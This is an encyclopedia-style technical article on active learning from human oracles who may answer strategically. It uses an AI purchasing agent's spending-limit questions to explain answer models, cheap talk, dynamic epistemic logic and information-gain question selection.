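# Active learning from human oracles whose answers may be strategic

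## Agents that ask and people who answer

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the program chooses the questions it learns from. Researchers call the source of the answers the oracle. It is usually a person, such as a linguist who transcribes speech, a doctor who reads scans or, increasingly, the user or manager an AI agent works for. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, for example by searching files, writing code or placing orders. Most of the theory assumes that the oracle's answers are true or wrong only by accident, but a person often has a stake in what the program does next. A *strategic answer* is one, true or false, that a person chooses for its effect on what the asker concludes, does or asks next.

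### Why an agent asks

Instructions leave out details that sometimes only the person who gave them can supply. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, describe a procurement manager with several purchasing agents. Each agent handles one purchase and lacks one specification, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. It can search earlier orders, which takes time and may turn up nothing, or it can ask the manager, who is often busy and answers one question at a time. While it waits for an answer, it can do work that does not depend on it, such as collecting suppliers' prices. An agent with plenty of such work left can do better by asking early, because the manager may answer before that work is done.

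An agent can also skip the question and act on its best guess. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks only if the improvement it expects from an answer outweighs the user's effort in reading the question and replying. On a household-planning benchmark, this method satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions reached 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, where users could easily correct a wrong result afterwards, asking first often brought no benefit.

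Current agents mostly ask too few questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On information-finding tasks, where users most often left requirements unstated, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already stated. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests with similar results. Ten language models asked too little, increasingly so as a conversation went on, and agents tended to invent missing details that their tools needed.

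Asking more often would help with this, but it would also make the result depend more on the answers. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the agent's task. Cases with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. This is only a correlation, and the conflicting answers may have come up on harder tasks.

### Queries, oracles and answer models

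A *query* is one question to the oracle, with a fixed set of possible answers. The formal study of queries goes back to Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), in which a program has to identify an unknown set by asking oracles questions. The simplest kind is the membership query, which asks whether a particular item belongs to the set. For example, if the set consists of all pairs of poker hands in which the first beats the second, a membership query presents two hands and the oracle answers yes or no. An equivalence query presents a description of the whole set and asks whether it is correct; if not, the oracle returns a counterexample. Angluin doubted, on grounds of competence rather than motive, that a human expert could answer equivalence queries correctly, and suggested checking the description against random examples instead.

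*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) describes the usual cycle. The program starts from a few labelled examples, queries the oracle for the label of one more, learns from the result and chooses the next. The aim is to need fewer labels, because labelling can be slow. Marking up the individual sounds in a recording, for example, can take 400 times as long as the recording lasts. In one artificial test, a classifier was right 70% of the time when trained on 30 randomly chosen examples and 90% of the time when trained on 30 it selected itself. The program usually just adds the oracle's label to its data as a fact.

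A more careful program needs an *answer model*: an assumption about how likely each answer is, given the truth and the question. Bayes' rule then shows how far to change its mind:

P(hypothesis | answer) ∝ P(hypothesis) × P(answer | hypothesis, question)

After each answer, the program's new confidence in a hypothesis is proportional to its old confidence times the probability of that answer if the hypothesis were true. That probability comes from the answer model, which contains everything the program assumes about the person. If the program assumes that the person always tells the truth, one false answer cuts its confidence in the true hypothesis to zero. No later answer can restore it, because each update multiplies the old confidence, which is now zero.

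In *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2016) call the standard answer model the "omniscient oracle". When asked about an item, this oracle draws a label from the true distribution of labels for that item. They attribute the model's popularity largely to its convenience for analysis, and they cite evidence that real people decline some questions and that earlier questions and incentives influence their answers.

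Recent work on AI agents mostly still assumes that the oracle is truthful. Wang and colleagues assume correct answers so that they can study timing and attention separately from reliability. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tests agents with a simulated user who supplies the information that the researchers removed from the task. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses users' true goals to train agents to ask questions, and acknowledges that real users may give noisy or incomplete feedback. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allow for uncertainty about what a user will say, but they model the interaction as an assistance game, in which the user and the agent share a single measure of success, so the user has nothing to gain by misleading the agent. These simplifications are sensible for deciding when to ask, but they leave out users who understand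 the question and know the answer but would rather give a different one.

### A purchasing agent and its supervisor

Suppose an organisation lets an AI agent buy its supplies. Before starting, the agent must set its own spending limit per order, between $0 and $1,000. One limit is right for the organisation. A lower one would hold up useful purchases, and a higher one would let wasteful ones through. The agent does not know the right limit and at first treats every limit in the range as equally likely to be right.

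The agent can ask its *supervisor*, the person who answers its questions and has some authority over it. The supervisor has handled these orders for years and knows the right limit, but would always like a limit $100 higher than the right one, because a higher limit means fewer requests for special approval. The organisation wants the limit to fit its own needs, so it leaves the final choice to the agent and the supervisor only answers questions.

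In a coarser version, there are eight possible limits, all equally likely at first, and the agent searches for the right one with yes-or-no questions.

### Four kinds of answerer

Suppose that the right limit is $400, and the agent asks whether it is more than $450. The true answer is no.

A truthful supervisor says no, and answers every other question correctly too.

A supervisor who makes random mistakes occasionally says yes when they mean to say no, after misreading a line in the budget, but these mistakes serve no purpose. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe an attempt to teach a program to read handwritten digits that failed for this sort of reason. The program asked people about blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7, and their answers were very inconsistent.

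An adversarial supervisor wants the agent to fail, perhaps out of resentment at having to work with it, and says yes because that takes the agent further from the right limit. Angluin and colleagues model this case by letting a malicious adversary choose which questions get false answers. The learner knows only an upper bound on the number of false answers. An adversary can also do damage without lying. In one proof in Angluin's earlier paper, the adversary rejects each guess as long as another candidate remains. Every reply is consistent with the last remaining candidate, but a learner with N candidates may need N − 1 queries.

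A strategic supervisor wants a limit of $500. If the agent assumes answers are true, this supervisor also says yes to the question about $450, because a no would push the limit too low. If the agent then asks whether the right limit is more than $800, the adversary says yes again, but the strategic supervisor truthfully says no, because a limit above $800 would be too high even for this supervisor. A supervisor is strategic because of the reason for the answers, and may still tell the truth most of the time.

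*Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) places strategic error between random and adversarial error. Its example is the fashion chain Zara, which predicted demand at each shop partly from requests by the shop's managers. Many managers misstated the quantities they needed because popular items were scarce and they wanted stock, not because they wished to ruin the forecasts.

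Random, adversarial and strategic errors call for different remedies. If errors are random and independent, the agent can repeat the question and go with the majority. This can fail with a strategic supervisor, who can repeat the same lie. If the supervisor is an adversary, the agent can do little beyond limiting the damage, but Chen and colleagues consider it often too pessimistic to assume an adversary. A strategic supervisor lies only when it is to their advantage, so changing the consequences of their answers can make them truthful again.

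A single reply seldom shows whether the person who gave it was honest or strategic. This is clearest with *abstention*, where the person declines to answer. Huang and colleagues describe someone sorting web pages by whether they are about basketball, who comes to a page selling basketball jerseys and has not yet decided whether such pages count. The right reply is an honest "I don't know", but a strategic supervisor can give the same reply to hide an unwelcome fact.

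The supervisor's room to answer strategically depends on what the agent can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on strategic communication into two groups. In one, the facts are verifiable, so a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie, as when a supervisor must attach documents to every answer. The other group starts from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), whose model became the standard one for *cheap talk*, meaning answers that are free to give, cannot be checked and bind nobody.

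### Utility, bias and equilibrium

In game theory, a party's *utility* is a number that expresses how good an outcome is by that party's own standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* stresses that the outcome can be anything the party cares about, including a feeling of guilt, and that the theory deals only with how the parties evaluate it. The supervisor's utility is highest when the limit is $100 above the right one and falls as the limit moves away from that point in either direction. The agent's builder gives the agent a utility that is highest at the right limit.

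*Bias*, written b, is the distance between the action the supervisor wants and the action that is best by the asker's own standard. Here it is $100. The term does not imply prejudice or a flaw in the supervisor's knowledge, which is perfect in this example. A 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture explains the idea with a policy adviser who always wants a somewhat higher decision than the decision-maker does. Both still want more when circumstances call for more. In the same way, the supervisor and the organisation both want a high limit when needs are great and a low one when they are small, so the supervisor's answers can be worth having despite the bias. The lecture assumes that the decision-maker knows the size of the bias and is ignorant only of the facts. With a real supervisor, the agent's builder would have to find out the size of the bias.

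A *strategy* is a complete plan. The supervisor's strategy specifies what to report for every possible right limit, and the agent's strategy specifies what limit to set after every possible report. Strategies form an *equilibrium* if no party can gain by changing only its own. Suppose the supervisor always reports the right limit and the agent always adopts the reported figure. If the right limit is $400, the supervisor can do better by reporting $500, so this pair of strategies is not an equilibrium. It would be one if the supervisor had no bias, because the supervisor could not gain by misreporting, nor the agent by setting a different limit.

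An equilibrium is useful for testing a design. If honest answers are not part of an equilibrium, the agent's builder is relying on the supervisor to answer honestly even when they would gain by doing otherwise. However, an equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and a supervisor who is new to the agent may not behave as it predicts.

### People who change their features

Research on *strategic classification* deals with a different problem, despite the similar name. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from the finding that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books that nobody reads. In their model, a Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A Contestant then changes his features (the facts about him that the rule takes into account)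 to be accepted, and each change has a cost. The Jury learns its rule from examples with true labels.

Chen and colleagues distinguish between people who can manipulate the features of a case and people who can manipulate its label, which tells the learner the right verdict. In the purchasing example, a supplier manipulates features by splitting one large order into two invoices so that each is under the limit, while the supervisor who overstates the right limit manipulates the label.

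Even research that combines strategic classification with active learning assumes an honest oracle. In *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron*, Balcan and Beyhaghi (2025) study a learner that screens applicants, such as job or loan applicants, and can pay an expert to judge some of them. The applicants may alter their features, but the expert always returns the true label. The algorithm asks only about applicants whom the current rule rejects. Applicants alter their features only when doing so will get them accepted, so those who are still rejected have not altered theirs, and the learner gets real features with true labels. The purchasing agent has no such expert, because the person who supplies its labels is biased.

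## Describing a question and its answer in logic

Before an agent can choose a question or interpret a reply, its builder needs a way to write down what the agent knows, what it is asking and how an answer changes what it knows. One way to do this is *dynamic epistemic logic*, which extends epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, to describe how events such as announcements change what people or programs know. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Plaza published the first such system in 1989.

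### Worlds and links

Suppose the purchasing agent wants to check two claims before it sets its spending limit: p, that orders have grown since last year, and q, that the main supplier has raised its prices. Either claim, if true, would be a reason for a higher limit. Each can be true or false, which gives four combinations that logicians call *possible worlds*.

| World | p: orders have grown | q: prices have risen |
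|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true |
| 2 | true | false |
| 3 | false | true |
| 4 | false | false |

An *epistemic model* consists of a set of worlds, a list of the facts that hold in each, and a relation for each agent that links the worlds that agent cannot tell apart. An agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every world the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. At the start, the purchasing agent cannot tell any of the four worlds apart, so it knows neither p nor q. The supervisor has seen every order but not the new price list, and so cannot tell world 1 from world 2, or world 3 from world 4. If world 2 is the actual one, the supervisor knows p, which is true in worlds 1 and 2, but does not know whether q is true.

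The same model also represents what the agent and the supervisor know about each other's knowledge. In all four worlds, the supervisor knows whether orders have grown. The agent therefore knows that the supervisor has the answer but doesn't know what it is, so the agent has a good reason to ask.

Every world also has a link to itself, so the actual world is always among those an agent considers possible. An agent in such a model therefore cannot "know" anything false. This fits the ordinary meaning of knowledge, but it means the model cannot represent an agent that has believed a lie.

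### Announcements that have to be true

In the simplest version of the logic, a public announcement of p removes every world in which p is false. If someone announces that orders have grown, worlds 3 and 4 disappear, and the agent knows p because p is true in both worlds that remain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) gives the rule for the formula [p!]G, which means "after the public announcement of p, G is true". The formula holds in a world if p is false there, or if G is true once the worlds without p are removed. The first condition reflects the assumption that announcements are truthful. In world 3, where orders have not grown, [p!]G holds for every G, including both "the agent knows p" and "the agent knows that p is false", so the rule gives no information about what a lie would do.

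According to the entry, the rule assumes that every announcement is true and that everyone accepts it without question. The entry describes these assumptions as unrealistic in many everyday situations. They can fail separately, since an agent may believe a supervisor who lies or doubt one who tells the truth.

### Asking, announcing and resolving

In a well-known puzzle, a father repeatedly asks some muddy children whether they know if their own foreheads are dirty, and each round of replies tells them more. Van Benthem and Minică (2012) point out in *Toward a Dynamic Logic of Questions* that the usual logics represent the children's answers but not the father's question. Their *epistemic issue model* adds an *issue relation* (≈) to the worlds, facts and indistinguishability relation (∼) of an ordinary epistemic model. The issue relation sorts the worlds into cells, and each cell is one possible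 answer to everything the agent has asked so far.

Asking "p?" keeps two worlds in the same cell only if they agree about p:

new ≈ = old ≈ ∩ {(w, v) : p has the same truth value in w and v}

An announcement, written p!, makes the same change to the other relation, ∼. It cuts the agent's ∼ links between worlds that disagree about p but keeps all the worlds in the model for later reference. The "resolve" action, written !, cuts every ∼ link between worlds in different cells of ≈, so the new ∼ is the old ∼ ∩ ≈. The table shows a sequence of these actions for the purchasing agent.

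| Action | Cells of the issue relation | Worlds the agent cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| Ask p? | {1, 2} {3, 4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| Ask q? | {1} {2} {3} {4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| Announce p! | {1} {2} {3} {4} | {1, 2} {3, 4} |
| Resolve | {1} {2} {3} {4} | {1} {2} {3} {4} |

The two questions change what is at issue but not what the agent knows. If world 2 is the actual one, the agent then learns from the announcement that orders have grown, and from the resolve action that prices have not risen. The two questions produce four cells here. One yes-or-no question can split a single cell into at most two, so no single yes-or-no question can replace the pair.

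Van Benthem and Minică prove from their axioms that if a factual statement is true, asking whether it is true and then resolving the question leaves the agent knowing it. The statement must be factual because the truth of a statement about knowledge can change as the agent learns. For example, "Orders have grown and you do not know it" may be true before someone announces it, but not afterwards.

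The resolve action involves no answerer. It separates the cells and leaves the actual world in its own cell, so the agent receives every answer it asked for, and all of them are correct. This is close to the omniscient oracle that Huang and colleagues criticised. The action is still useful for planning, because the logic's operator R expresses what the agent would know if all open issues were resolved. Before anyone answers, a builder can use R to check whether a list of questions would be enough to set the limit.

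### Announcing something false

Van Benthem and Minică do not require the announcement "p!" to be truthful, because they want announcing to be symmetric with asking. Anyone can ask "p?" in a world where p is false, so "p!" has to be possible there too. They remark that their results are easy to state both for announcements that must be truthful and for those that need not be.

The resulting action is possible in every world, but it is not a lie in the ordinary sense. Suppose that world 3 is the actual one, so orders have not grown, but the supervisor still announces p. The announcement cuts the links between worlds 1 and 2 on one side and worlds 3 and 4 on the other. From world 3, the agent's only remaining link is to world 4. Because p is false in both, the agent now knows that orders have *not* grown, the opposite of what the supervisor said. Announcing "not p" would have cut the same links,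 so in effect p! reveals whether p is true, whichever of the two the speaker asserts.

The axiom for knowledge after an announcement gives the same result:

[p!]Kψ ↔ (p ∧ K(p → [p!]ψ)) ∨ (¬p ∧ K(¬p → [p!]ψ))

Here K means "the agent knows". If p is true, the agent afterwards knows whatever is true in all the p-worlds it considered possible, and if p is false, it knows whatever is true in all the other worlds it considered possible. Van Benthem and Minică note that the part after "∨" is unnecessary if announcements must be truthful.

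Any logic of lying must at least allow the actual world to drop out of the worlds an agent considers possible, since this is what happens when a lie misleads the agent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerbrandy and Groeneveld allowed this in a logic where agents take new information to be true whether or not it is. A world in this logic need not be linked to itself, so the relation between worlds describes belief rather than knowledge.

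### Yes, no and "I don't know"

A real answerer may not know the answer. *Question–Answer Games*, by Ågotnes, van Benthem and colleagues, describes someone lost in Manhattan who points to the right and asks a stranger whether this is the way to the railway station. They interpret each reply as an announcement about the stranger's knowledge. "Yes" announces that the stranger knows it is the way, "no" that the stranger knows it is not, and "I don't know" that the stranger does not know whether it is. Each reply removes the worlds in which its announcement would be false.

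Even "I don't know" can be informative. Suppose the purchasing agent asks the supervisor, who has not seen the price list, whether it is true both that orders have grown and that prices have risen. In worlds 3 and 4, the supervisor knows that orders have not grown and can answer no. In worlds 1 and 2, the supervisor knows that orders have grown but not whether prices have risen, and has to say "I don't know", from which the agent can conclude that orders have grown.

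This conclusion depends on the supervisor being honest, and Ågotnes and colleagues explicitly assume truthful answers. A supervisor who knows that orders have not grown but wants a higher limit would gain by pretending not to know. The agent would remove worlds 3 and 4, one of which is the actual world, and raise the limit. Pretending not to know can therefore create a false belief as well as hide a fact. Ågotnes and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to answer as an announcement with no content, so a refusal would not have this effect.

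They also observe that the stranger has no stake in the matter and is not playing a game. In their own games, each player has a stake in what the other learns, but the rules oblige the players to answer.

### From "the supervisor says p" to "p"

The logics described so far mostly have announcements without speakers. To add a speaker b, van Benthem and Minică use a common method, which replaces "b tells a that p" with a public announcement of whatever must be true for b to say it. The announcement is usually that b knows p, and perhaps also that b believes a does not know p. This replacement assumes that the speaker is honest. Van Benthem and Minică mention in a footnote that a listener might weight a source by its reliability, but they do not pursue this.

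They treat questions in the same way. An ordinary question indicates that the asker does not know the answer and thinks the other person might. In one of their examples, this is enough for the person asked to work out the answer. Something similar could happen when the purchasing agent asks a question. Suppose the agent has now read the price list, and the supervisor knows this. The agent asks whether orders and prices have both risen. If prices had not risen, the agent would already know that the answer was no and would have no reason to ask. The supervisor can therefore infer from the question that prices have risen. Since the supervisor already knows that orders have grown or not, it has the full answer and can consider what the agent will do with it before replying.

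A more general method uses *event models*, which list possible events and give each a *precondition*, a statement that must be true for the event to occur. When an event occurs, only the worlds that meet its precondition remain. Van Benthem and Minică give each answer the precondition that its content is true. In an answer model, this corresponds to giving a "yes" to "p?" probability zero in every world where p is false.

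A builder who suspects strategic answers can keep this method and change the precondition. For example, the precondition of "yes" could be that the supervisor wants the agent to believe p. If the supervisor wants this in all four worlds, because a belief in growing orders always raises the limit, then "yes" removes no worlds and the agent learns nothing from it. The logic can easily represent such an answer, but someone who knows the supervisor's motives has to supply the right precondition.

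### Questions as steps in an inquiry

An agent usually needs to combine several answers. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed the *interrogative model of inquiry* for this purpose. An Inquirer starts with a background theory and a main question. At each step, the Inquirer either deduces something from what is already established or puts a smaller question to a source of information, often called Nature, and adds the answer to the premises.

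*The Interrogative Model of Inquiry and Inquiry Learning* (Genot and Gulz, 2016) illustrates the model with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse has been stolen and its trainer killed. The police suspect Fitzroy Simpson, a stranger whom the stable-boy had chased off with the watchdog that evening. Holmes asks a small question, whether the dog barked during the night. It did not, or not enough to wake the two lads in the loft. A watchdog barks at strangers, so the thief was someone the dog knew well, which rules out Simpson. The question looked irrelevant to people who had not foreseen the deduction its answer would complete.

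Unlike the logic of issues, Hintikka's model includes this connection between asking and reasoning. *Socratic Epistemology* traces it to Aristotle, who noticed that some answers in a cross-examination are perfectly predictable because they follow from earlier ones. A questioner can deduce such answers without asking. For instance, the purchasing agent need not ask whether the right limit is more than $300 if the supervisor has already said it is more than $500.

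Whether an answer is true matters when the Inquirer adds it to the premises. Hintikka calls an inquiry "pure discovery" when all answers are known to be true, and shows that choosing the best question is then essentially the same problem as choosing the best premise in a deduction. Genot and Gulz describe pure discovery as the model's default, which the Inquirer maintains for as long as possible.

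Hintikka introduced *bracketing* to handle answers that might be false. The Inquirer sets a doubtful answer aside, along with everything that depends on it, and may reinstate it later. When to bracket an answer is a matter of strategy, not part of the rules of the game. Genot and Gulz list some occasions for it: an answer contradicts what the Inquirer had deduced, two sources disagree, or an action based on the conclusions does not have the expected result.

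Başkent (2016), in *Towards Paraconsistent Inquiry*, objects that an Inquirer who does not yet know the truth cannot tell which answers to set aside. A child whose parents give her a wrong answer, by mistake or as a lie, may simply accept it. Hintikka had already seen this difficulty and asked how anyone could hope to write realistic rules for rejecting a witness's answers. Başkent instead proposes a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement the way it does in classical logic. The Inquirer can then keep two conflicting answers and treat the conflict as information.

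Neither proposal is much help against a consistent liar. Suppose again that the right limit is $400 and the supervisor answers every question as if it were $500. The supervisor says that the limit is more than $450 and not more than $550. These answers never conflict, so the agent has no reason to bracket any of them and no contradiction to reason about. The remaining warning sign would be a bad result, but a limit that is $100 too high may let wasteful orders through for a long time before anyone notices. Bracketing would also discard information. If the agent knew that this supervisor overstates the limit by $100, it could conclude from the "yes" about $450 that the right limit is more than $350.

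### Questions as sets of answers

*Inquisitive semantics* gives questions meanings, as logicians usually do for statements. An *information state* is a set of worlds that are still possible, and the meaning of a question is the set of information states that settle it. In the four-world example, {1, 2} and {3, 4} settle "p?", as does any subset of either, because further information cannot reopen a settled question.

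For yes-or-no questions, this is equivalent to the cells of an issue relation. Inquisitive semantics can also represent questions whose answers overlap. Suppose the agent has learned that costs have risen because of larger orders, higher prices or both, which rules out world 4, and asks which reason applies. The answer "larger orders" corresponds to {1, 2} and "higher prices" to {1, 3}. World 1 is in both sets, whereas the cells of an issue relation cannot overlap.

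When answers overlap, a truthful answerer can have a choice between them. If the supervisor has since read the price list and knows that both reasons apply, either answer is true. Hamami's *An Inquisitive Formalization of Interrogative Inquiry* combines inquisitive semantics with Hintikka's model and represents this choice by an *answering rule*, which picks one of the available answers. Some rules pick the most informative answer and others the least informative.

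Hamami's definition requires an answer to be true in every world that the answerer considers possible. The answerer also has to give an answer if they have one, and says something empty only if they do not. Hamami proves that, under these conditions, a yes-or-no question has the same effect whatever answering rule the answerer follows. A builder can therefore use yes-or-no questions to stop a truthful supervisor from choosing which truth to tell. The proof does not cover a supervisor who says "yes" knowing that the answer is "no", or who knows the answer and claims not to.

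## Choosing the next question when answers are taken as true

At each turn of the active-learning loop, the agent scores the questions it could ask against a record of the hypotheses that are still possible, then asks the oracle the highest-scoring one. It stops when it has enough information or when another question is not worth asking. The record can be a *version space*, which is the set of hypotheses consistent with every answer so far, or a probability distribution over the hypotheses. Either way, the agent needs an answer model to score a question. This model is an assumption about how the answer depends on the truth.

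### Halving the version space

In the coarse version of the purchasing example, let the eight possible limits be $100, $200 and so on up to $800, with $400 still the right one. The agent can use Angluin's membership queries if it treats its task as learning the set of order sizes within the right limit. Asking whether a $450 order belongs to this set is the same as asking whether the right limit is more than $450.

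A truthful answer to that question, whether yes or no, removes four of the eight limits. The agent then looks for a question that halves the remaining four.

| Question | True answer | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | $100 to $800 |
| More than $450? | no | $100, $200, $300, $400 |
| More than $250? | yes | $300, $400 |
| More than $350? | yes | $400 |

Three questions are always enough, and no method can guarantee success with fewer. Two yes-or-no answers have only four possible patterns, so they can distinguish at most four limits. In general, k answers can distinguish at most 2^k hypotheses. An agent that can always split the version space evenly needs only ten questions for a thousand hypotheses.

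The agent can't always find a question that splits the remaining limits evenly. If the supervisor would confirm or reject only one particular figure at a time, each "no" would rule out a single limit, and the agent would need up to seven questions, or 4.4 on average. Angluin's adversary, who rejects one guess after another, exploits the same weakness. In such cases, the agent does best to choose the question that comes closest to an even split, a strategy called *generalized binary search*.

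In the answer model behind halving, the probability of "yes" to "more than $450?" is 1 if the right limit is above $450 and 0 if it is not. Crossing out limits is an application of Bayes' rule in which the agent multiplies its confidence in each limit by 1 or 0. The assumption that the supervisor is truthful enters the calculation only through the likelihood.

If the supervisor, who wants a limit of $500, falsely says yes to the first question, the limits from $500 to $800 remain. The agent asks whether the right limit is more than $650 and then whether it is more than $550. The supervisor truthfully says no both times, so the agent settles on $500. It cannot detect the lie, because each of the eight possible patterns of three answers fits exactly one limit. Halving is fast because the agent never asks a redundant question, but only redundant questions could produce a contradiction, and even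 then only if the supervisor lied inconsistently.

### Expected information gain

Halving by counting works when all hypotheses are equally likely and the answers are certain. A more general score is the *expected information gain* (EIG), the average reduction in uncertainty that a question should bring. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Eight equally likely limits have an entropy of 3 bits, four have 2 bits, and a single remaining limit has none. If θ is the right limit, x the question and y the answer, then

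EIG(x) = H[p(θ)] − E_y H[p(θ | y, x)]

The first term is the uncertainty before the question, and the second is the uncertainty after it, averaged over the possible answers. The table compares a balanced question with an unbalanced one.

| | More than $450? | More than $750? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Entropy after "yes" | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Entropy after "no" | 2 bits | 2.81 bits |
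| Average entropy afterwards | 2 bits | 2.46 bits |
| Expected information gain | 1 bit | 0.54 bits |

The unbalanced question could settle the matter at once, but seven times out of eight it removes only one limit.

The same quantity can be written in terms of the answers:

EIG(x) = H[p(y | x)] − E_θ H[p(y | θ, x)]

The first term measures how hard the answer is to predict, and the second measures how hard it would still be to predict if the agent already knew the truth. The second term comes entirely from the answer model. It is zero for an oracle who is always right, and the rule then reduces to generalized binary search, as Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) note in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*. If the supervisor gives a wrong answer at random one time in ten, the second term is 0.47 bits, so the balanced question is worth 0.53 bits, slightly less than the unbalanced question is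 worth with a supervisor who never errs.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why the second term matters with a game of guessing a famous person. The answer to "Is this person European?" is hard to predict (0.97 bits) but nearly certain once one knows who the person is (0.17 bits), so asking gains 0.80 bits. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as hard to predict (0.89 bits), but knowing who the person is barely helps (0.88 bits), so asking would gain only 0.01 bits.

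The agent calculates the gain from its own answer model, so the score measures how much more certain it will become, not how much closer it will get to the truth. The supervisor who lied once in the example above reduced the agent's entropy from 3 bits to zero, just as an honest supervisor would have. An agent that assumed honesty would score the first question at 1 bit even if the supervisor would say yes whatever the right limit was.

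### When a question is worth the interruption

Information is useful to an agent only if it can improve a decision. The *value of information* (VOI) counts only that improvement:

VOI(x) = E_y [ max_a E[U(a, θ) | y, x] ] − max_a E[U(a, θ)]

U is the organisation's utility and a is the agent's action. The first term is the expected utility if the agent hears the answer and then takes the best action. The second is the expected utility if it acts now.

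Suppose the only decision today is whether to place one order for $250. Placing it gains the organisation $40 if the order is within the right limit and loses $40 otherwise, while not placing it gains nothing. Six of the eight possible limits are above $250, so placing the order without asking is worth $20 on average.

| | More than $450? | More than $250? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
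| Average result after asking | $20 | $30 |
| Value of information | $0 | $10 |

The question about $450 is more informative, but it has no value for this decision. After a "yes", the agent places the order, as it would have done without asking. After a "no", two of the four remaining limits are above $250 and two are below, so placing the order is no better than not placing it. The question about $250 is worth $10 because a "no" stops the agent from placing a bad order.

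An agent should ask its best question when the question's value exceeds the cost of asking, including the supervisor's time and any delay. If an interruption costs $6, the question about $250 is worth asking. If it costs $12, the agent should place the order without asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent follows a rule of this kind. Choudhury and colleagues' framework allows any utility, and they describe information gain as the most common choice. Information gain is reasonable when the answers will serve many later decisions that the agent cannot yet foresee. In their simple forms, both scores account for only the next question, so they can undervalue a question that is useful mainly because of what the agent could ask afterward.

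The value of information also depends on the answer model. The supervisor who wants the limit to be $100 too high would say yes to the $250 order even if the right limit were $200. The average result after asking is then $25 rather than $30, so the question is worth only $5. If the interruption cost is $6, an agent that assumes honesty will ask the question when it would do better not to.

### How often deployed agents ask

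Published data on how often working agents stop to ask come mostly from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of its stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic takes the increase with complexity as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

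Anthropic also found that the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) found the opposite in almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code stopped to ask in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2%. Users also objected to or corrected its work after roughly 46% of their prompts. The results may differ from Anthropic's because the *SWE-chat* sample consists of early adopters working on public projects. Some of the corrections probably concern things the agent could have asked about first, but the data do not show how many.

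The agents ask few questions, and tests suggest that they miss many of the ones they need. *Ask or Assume* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) divides the work between one component that looks for missing information and another that writes the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this raised the share of incompletely described tasks solved from 61.2% to 69.4%. According to *CONTRA* (2026), methods that let the model decide whether to ask, including this one, still often miss necessary questions. *CONTRA* instead collects many candidate questions and keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves, a criterion similar to the value of information. With a limit of five questions, it identified the necessary ones more accurately than three other methods for all four coding agents tested.

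### Language models that choose questions by information gain

BED-LLM adds the active-learning loop to an existing language model without retraining it. The model generates hypotheses, and BED-LLM discards any that conflict with earlier answers and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then generates candidate questions and estimates how likely each answer would be under each hypothesis. BED-LLM asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

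Choudhury and colleagues tested this on the game 20 Questions with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 objects, using six models that are now about two years old. GPT-4o identified 45% of the celebrities when it asked whatever question it judged most informative, 63% when it split its hypotheses as evenly as possible, and 86% with BED-LLM. Across all models and categories, BED-LLM improved on the first method by an average of 37.4 percentage points. Discarding hypotheses that conflicted with earlier answers mattered as much as scoring the questions. Without that step, GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25%. The step would also make a lie more damaging, because a false answer to a clear question would lead the program to discard the right hypothesis every time the model suggested it.

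Other researchers train a model to ask better questions, so that it need not calculate the gain each time. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* trains a small model, the "clarifier", to watch another agent handle customer requests for a shop. After each action, the clarifier either asks the customer a question or lets the agent continue. Its reward for a question is

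R = log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)

averaged over the words and symbols of the goal. The goal is what the customer really wants. The researchers know it because it comes with each task in τ-Bench, the existing set of test tasks they used. In one case a customer wanted to exchange a pair of sneakers. A question that merely asked the customer to confirm this earned −0.05, while one that asked how they would pay earned 0.65, because the answer supplied a missing detail.

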